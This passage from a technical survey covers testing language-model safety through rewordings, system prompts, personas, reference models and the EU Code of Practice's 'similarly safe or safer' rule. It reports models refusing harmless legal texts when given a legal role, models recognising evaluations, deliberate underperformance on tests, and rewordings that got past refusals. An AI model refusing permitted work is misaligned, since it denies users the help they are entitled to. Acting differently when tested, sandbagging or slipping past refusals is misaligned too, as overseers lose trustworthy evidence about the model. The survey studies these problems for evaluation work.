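*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)).

Here *f* is the system under test. Whenever the inputs have the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs should have the relation *R*ₒ. If *f* squares a number and *x*₂ is −*x*₁, the two outputs should be equal. If *f* is a language model and *x*₂ is a rewording of *x*₁, the model should help with both or refuse both. For the two system prompts in the nurse example, *R*ₒ is "at least as willing to answer". The tester can check these rules without knowing the right output for either input.

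Changing the unexecuted code in a compiler test, as Orion does, relies on a metamorphic relation too. The two procedures match closely:

| Step | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Run a valid program and save its output | Send a request and note whether the model refuses |
| Change | Delete statements that never ran | Reword the request |
| Reason to expect the same result | A record of the lines that ran | Somebody's judgement that the meaning is the same |
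| Compare | Check that the outputs are identical | Label both replies as refusals or not |
| Possible causes of a difference | A miscompilation | An inconsistent model, a changed meaning, a wrong label or chance |

The analogy fails at the third step. In compiler testing, the record of executed lines proves that the deleted code did not run. A model processes every word of its prompt, so there is no comparable proof that two prompts are equivalent for it. For example, deleting "secretly" from "How can I secretly record a colleague?" may turn a request for help with spying into an ordinary question about taking minutes.

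Cho and colleagues measured how much this matters on ordinary language tasks, such as answering questions and judging whether a review is positive. They applied 36 relations to three older models in about 560,000 tests, and the outputs violated the relation in 18% of them. They checked 967 of these violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. For instance, one intended misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

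In about 27% of the tests, the outputs satisfied the relation even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. Compiler tests that change unexecuted code also miss common-mode failures, in which the same error affects every version of a program. *Metamorphic Testing of Transpilers via Mutation Consistency of Programs* (Papaleo, Guglielmo and Denaro, 2026) gives the example of a faulty translator that reverses the order of a traffic light's colours in every version.

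### Testing the claims in a system card

A tester also has to decide which behaviour to check. In October 2026, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, took their tests from what developers had published about their own models. They used the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and looked at three subjects: self-harm and mental health, violence and other harm, and bias. Their method has six steps:

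1. Find the claims. Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards, and three researchers judged that 56 were claims about the model.
2. Keep those that prompts can test. This left 29. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.
3. Match each claim to existing test prompts. The researchers chose 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public collection, and found relevant ones for 17 of the 29 claims.
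4. Decide whether a refusal is the right result. It was for 11 claims, nine of which had matching prompts. One claim that failed this check was that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, since a harmful reply would agree with it.
5. Vary the requests. Software swapped words for near-synonyms, added or removed an adjective or adverb, switched between first and third person in either direction, paraphrased the whole request, or replaced one social group with another. It could apply several changes in a row. Automatic filters then removed variations that were ungrammatical, unnatural or too far from the original meaning, which left 1,836.
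6. Compare the replies. Three classifier models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. If the model had refused the original but appeared to comply with a variation, three people checked whether the variation still had the same harmful intent and whether the reply really complied.

Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The variations then produced these results:

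| | Number |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the model had refused the original | 3,417 |
| Apparent changes from refusal to compliance | 312 |
| Of these, variations that kept the harmful intent | 88 |
| Of these, replies that really complied | 19 |

Only 6% of the alarms were real, eight for Claude and 11 for GPT-5.5. A few invalid programs cause the same problem in compiler testing. In a separate sample of 150 variations, 89% kept the original intent. If that sample is typical, the intent changed in about 360 of the 3,417 comparisons, which is more than the total number of alarms. A model that works properly will answer many requests that have become harmless, and each answer looks like a failure. The classifiers added more false alarms. In 94 of the 135 cases where the intent was the same or unclear, people judged that the reply did not comply.

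Repeating the test would not have removed these false alarms, because a model will keep answering a request that has become harmless. When Moshood and colleagues sent the 312 flagged variations four more times, the classifiers labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliant.

The 19 real cases are good evidence that rewording can get past a refusal in both models, though it rarely did. They came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and original request where a comparison was possible. The true number of cases could be higher, since people read only the replies that the classifiers had flagged. The test also looked for changes in only one direction, so it measured neither the shift nor the churn caused by rewording.

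The researchers traced the 19 cases to six of the nine claims and counted all six claims as contradicted. This result is weaker because it depends on how they read the claims. For example, Anthropic had written that Claude's habit of abstaining on one bias benchmark "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", and the researchers treated a list of slurs, given in reply to an unrelated request, as a counterexample. The reply was a real failure, but Anthropic may have meant the sentence to apply only to the benchmark. The three researchers also often disagreed about whether a refusal was the right test of a claim.

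### How far do system prompts move refusals?

Moshood and colleagues used no system prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. They tested ten open models on 850 safe and unsafe requests, and three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

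A model may refuse more unsafe requests because it has become better at telling them apart from safe ones, or because it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that it refuses and *F* the share of safe ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher *d*′ means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means that the model is readier to refuse.

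The system prompts mainly changed *c*. It averaged 0.553 with prompts to answer and 0.302 with prompts to refuse, and it moved in this direction in all 13 models. More detailed instructions also lowered *c*, with no significant effect on *d*′. At a typical *d*′ of 2.37, going from the higher *c* to the lower one has this effect:

```text
unsafe requests refused:   74%  ->  81%
safe requests refused:      4%  ->   7%
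```

So a tester who sends only harmful requests could mistake a model that refuses more readily for one with better judgement. The size of these effects is uncertain because a small language model labelled the replies. When one person labelled 105 replies from the commercial models, their labels matched the small model's on 69% of them.

### Roles, personas and languages

Stating a profession can make a model less helpful, even when the request is harmless. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers. Before each request, they added a sentence in which the user claimed to be either a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a supreme court. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, each sentence significantly raised refusals in three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, rarely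 refused with or without them.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs the models refused to process when the prompt stated no role and when it stated the supreme-court role.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
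| Apertus 8B | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

A legal job is, if anything, a reason to help with a court judgment, so the rise in Llama's refusals in English is clearly a fault. Gemma's refusals increased on the artificial requests but almost disappeared on the real texts, which suggests that tests should include the work a model will actually do. The main comparison had no irrelevant role, such as a gardener. Adding one as a null comparison would show whether the models react to legal authority or to any introduction.

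The table also shows that language can matter as much as the role. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared safety judgements of the same prompts across South Asian languages, on a scale from 0 (complete consistency) to 2 (an even split among four possible judgements). Scores ranged from 0.51 for Grok-3 to 1.35 for a Mistral model.

Giving a model a role based on race, religion, gender or disability may not be a neutral change, though it looks like one, because the model might reasonably decline to speak for a whole group. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 such roles on 16 open models, with three tasks and nine wordings. Some prompts asked how a Black or Muslim person, for example, would label a text. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the role and the wording. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Gemma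 2 9B refused 13.2% of the time with a role and almost never without one, while Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1% of the time with a role.

Adding a role doesn't always increase refusals, either. In one experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), every persona tested sharply reduced them. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000. At first, the models in character answered more unsafe requests than the same models without a role, but also refused more safe ones. A change in readiness to refuse can't explain both results, so in Gupta and Tanwisuth's terms *d*′ must have fallen.

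The difference on unsafe requests shrank over conversations of more than 100 exchanges, as the models drifted back towards their usual behaviour. A tester who compares prompts only on the first message would overstate the difference for long conversations, and could miss problems that appear later. In conversations about the character itself, for example, the models refused more and more safe requests.

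## Does agreement with a reference show that a model is safe?

Comparing a model with a reference measures how much its behaviour has changed. The people who release, use or regulate the model want to know whether it is safe. A developer can try to get from one to the other with a short argument:

1. Experts evaluated the reference thoroughly and found its risks acceptable.
2. The variant behaves like the reference on a set of tests.
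3. The variant's risks are therefore acceptable too.

This saves a lot of work, because a comparison can run automatically, while a thorough evaluation needs experts. Suppose that in real use the reference gives harmful replies to a share *r* of requests, and that the variant's share is higher by *d*. The variant's rate is then

*r* + *d*.

If the evaluation shows that *r* is below 1% and the comparison shows that *d* is below 2 points, the variant's rate is below 3%. This conclusion extends to real-world use only if both limits hold there too.

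### Inherited faults

A comparison measures only *d*. A quantized or fine-tuned copy starts from the reference's weights, so it usually has the reference's faults, and the two models agree on them. In Kaya's test of 400 disguised harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy both complied with 126, none of which affect the result of McNemar's test. A perfect copy would have complied with all 180 requests that the original complied with, and would have passed with a shift of zero.

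*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two of Meta's Llama models both got an exam question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of them handles images as well as text, and the researchers say the overlap is consistent with Meta having built it on a related text-only model. The figure comes from one pair of models answering multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show how often copies inherit unsafe behaviour.

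A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the original evaluation was meant to find these faults, not the comparison, but then the evidence for the variant can never be better than the evidence for the reference. A tester can at least report the variant's own rate of harmful replies next to the shift, which takes no extra work because the labels already exist. Recording which models relied on which reference also helps, because the developer then knows which models to check when somebody finds a fault in the reference.

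### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

Comparing a language model with one from another company may not catch an inherited fault. Unrelated C compilers rarely give the same wrong answer, but unrelated language models do so much more often. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of models from two public leaderboards chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
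|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Some of this agreement probably arises because the questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. Whatever the cause, a tester can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer by comparing answers.

Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average agreed with other models' errors about 5 points more often, while having the same developer added only 2 points. Models from different developers may also not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 Helm questions (22%), and gave different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no public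 statement that the two models are related.

High overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this. For two independent models that each get 90% of four-option questions right, the calculation is:

```text
both right:            0.9 × 0.9        = 81.0%
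same wrong answer:     0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3  =  0.3%
expected agreement:                       81.3%
```

Their similarity score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. If these two models agree on 91% of the questions, they score about 0.52, so they are far from independent. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

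Voting is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

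A smaller study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found signs that GPT and Claude models share some of their confident errors. Four models all failed the same six of 46 science questions. One of the study's comparisons involved only 12 shared errors and was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the larger study.

The judge that labels the replies can share the mistakes too, marking a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model judge free-text answers. It rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This bias should mostly cancel out when a tester compares a copy with its original, because both resemble the judge about equally, but not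 when the reference comes from another model family.

The Colombian results also provide the best argument for comparing unrelated models. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have shared a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. On another 14.1%, the majority vote was wrong but at least one model was right. A tester could find those errors by investigating every disagreement, but would miss them by accepting the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's results are similarly encouraging, since most of the faults their programs shared also caused some failures that were not shared. However, investigating every disagreement among 15 models is laborious, and exam questions are only indirect evidence about refusals. Companies may train their models to refuse similar requests or different ones.

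### Inputs that nobody tried

The limit on *d* applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. Suppose that a tester draws *N* prompts at random from real use and finds none on which only the variant gives a harmful reply. The true share of such prompts could still be as high as about

3 / *N*,

with 95% confidence. For 3,000 prompts, this is one in 1,000, so a service that handles ten million requests a day could still give 10,000 new harmful replies a day.

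Even this limit is too optimistic if people later use the model in other ways. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift when it wrote its own replies, but became more harmful when the test supplied the first few words of the reply. Testers can sample prompts from real conversations, use model diffing to look for differences nobody predicted, and add new kinds of prompt as users send them. These steps make an unnoticed difference less likely but cannot rule one out.

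### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in both directions, since a model might behave well because it is being watched or badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models to detect test prompts. For every model, the classifier scored a random test prompt above a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models' internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the models act on it. The classifier could also be picking up differences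 in style between the two sets of prompts.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being tested often behave more safely. This could simply be because blatant requests are easy to recognise as tests and to refuse. Experiments that add or remove thoughts about being tested are more informative. In some, this changed how often a model acted covertly. In others, on reasoning models with published weights, it had little or no effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls evaluation awareness the blind spot of every behavioural test, and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

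A comparison has some protection against this problem. Let *a* be how much lower a model's rate of harmful replies is in tests than in real use. Then

measured shift = real shift − (*a* of the variant − *a* of the reference).

If both models react to tests in the same way, the effect cancels out. If they don't, it can hide a real loss, as in this invented example:

| | Harmful replies in tests | Harmful replies in real use | *a* |
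|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| Variant | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Shift | 0 points | +3 points | |

A quantized copy probably recognises tests about as well as its original does. A new release is riskier, because the ability to recognise tests grows with model size. Testers can measure each model's awareness of being tested along with its behaviour, and can make the tests look more like real use. With access to the weights, they may also be able to suppress that awareness. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it noticed a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This is encouraging, but the method may not work as well on behaviour that wasn't deliberately trained into the model.

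### References that drift

Developers often compare each release with the one before it. If the non-inferiority margin is 2 points, every release can be slightly less than 2 points worse than the last and still be within the margin:

```text
original model:       2% harmful replies
after 1 release:      4%
after 5 releases:    12%
after 10 releases:   22%
```

The total loss is almost 20 points, though no single comparison had to exceed the margin.

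This worst case is unlikely with a small test. With 1,000 prompts and 8% churn, a model that is really 1.9 points worse passes only about 3% of the time. The worst case becomes more likely as the test gets larger. With 6,300 prompts, most models that are really 1 point worse would pass, and after ten such releases the model would be 10 points worse in total.

Developers can prevent small losses from accumulating by also comparing each release with a fixed reference and limiting the total loss. If every release must be within 2 points of that reference, the total loss cannot exceed 2 points, however many releases there are. Old compiler versions are useful references too, because they lack the errors that developers have introduced more recently.

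A fixed reference becomes less useful as it ages. An old chat model may be unable to do the tasks that people give a new agent, which leaves nothing to compare on those tasks. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model, and saved replies cover only the prompts that somebody saved. Eventually the developer has to evaluate a newer model thoroughly from scratch and make that the fixed reference.

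### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulation already formally uses references. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

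The chapter eases some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider applies both labels separately to each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
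- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a provider's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must meet three more:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within "a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
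- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. In return, it can skip these duties:

| Duty | When the provider can skip it |
|---|---|
| Having independent outside experts evaluate the model as part of the full risk assessment | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
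| Giving outside evaluators free access after release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Updating the report to the AI Office every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | If the model is similarly safe or safer on every risk identified |
| Publishing a summary of the report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | If all its models are similarly safe or safer |

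The first exemption is probably the most valuable, since the chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. But the provider still has to assess the model's risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. Its report to the AI Office must also explain how both models meet the conditions.

Inferring a model's safety from a reference model works best when both belong to the same family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it has good grounds to claim that Sonnet is similarly safe, because a less capable model should be less useful for building a weapon.

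The benchmark condition is a weaker guide to how a model tends to behave. It treats a low score as reassuring, which makes sense for a test of skill at cyberattacks but not for a test of refusals. Some of Kadadekar's quantized copies scored slightly lower than their originals on quality but refused far fewer harmful requests. These models are too small to fall under the rules, but a large one could change in the same way. The condition on known differences would rule out a copy that refuses less only if the provider had measured its refusals. A model that deliberately does badly on a test would also look safer under the benchmark condition. Samwald and colleagues anticipate this and require evaluation methods that minimise the risk of such deception.

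The chapter also allows a reference that has never been through the full assessment, as long as it was on the market early enough. A model compared with such a reference could inherit its undetected faults, though the condition about other reasonable grounds gives some protection. The risk shrinks over time, because a model no more capable than one from mid-2025 is now well behind the frontier.

The rules are less clear on whether a model that qualified by comparison can later serve as a reference itself. If it can, small increases in capability could accumulate from one reference to the next. But such a model may have skipped the outside evaluation, so it arguably has not completed the full assessment that a reference needs. If a reference loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it skipped.

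These provisions do not appear to have changed in 2026. In September, the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 text. The experts who drafted the chapter had, however, recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The law around the Code has changed more, and the European Parliament Research service's *AI Act* describes amendments adopted in May 2026 that mainly postponed rules for high-risk AI systems. It adds that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October, so the Code remains the practical guide. Unlike such standards, the Code does not give providers that follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

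Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrections. Martino Lena (2026) explains these powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* and argues that compliance still depends partly on criteria that the providers choose. This is true of the comparison with a reference, because the provider picks the reference, the benchmarks and the safety margin. The chapter gives no number for how much worse a "similarly safe" model may be.
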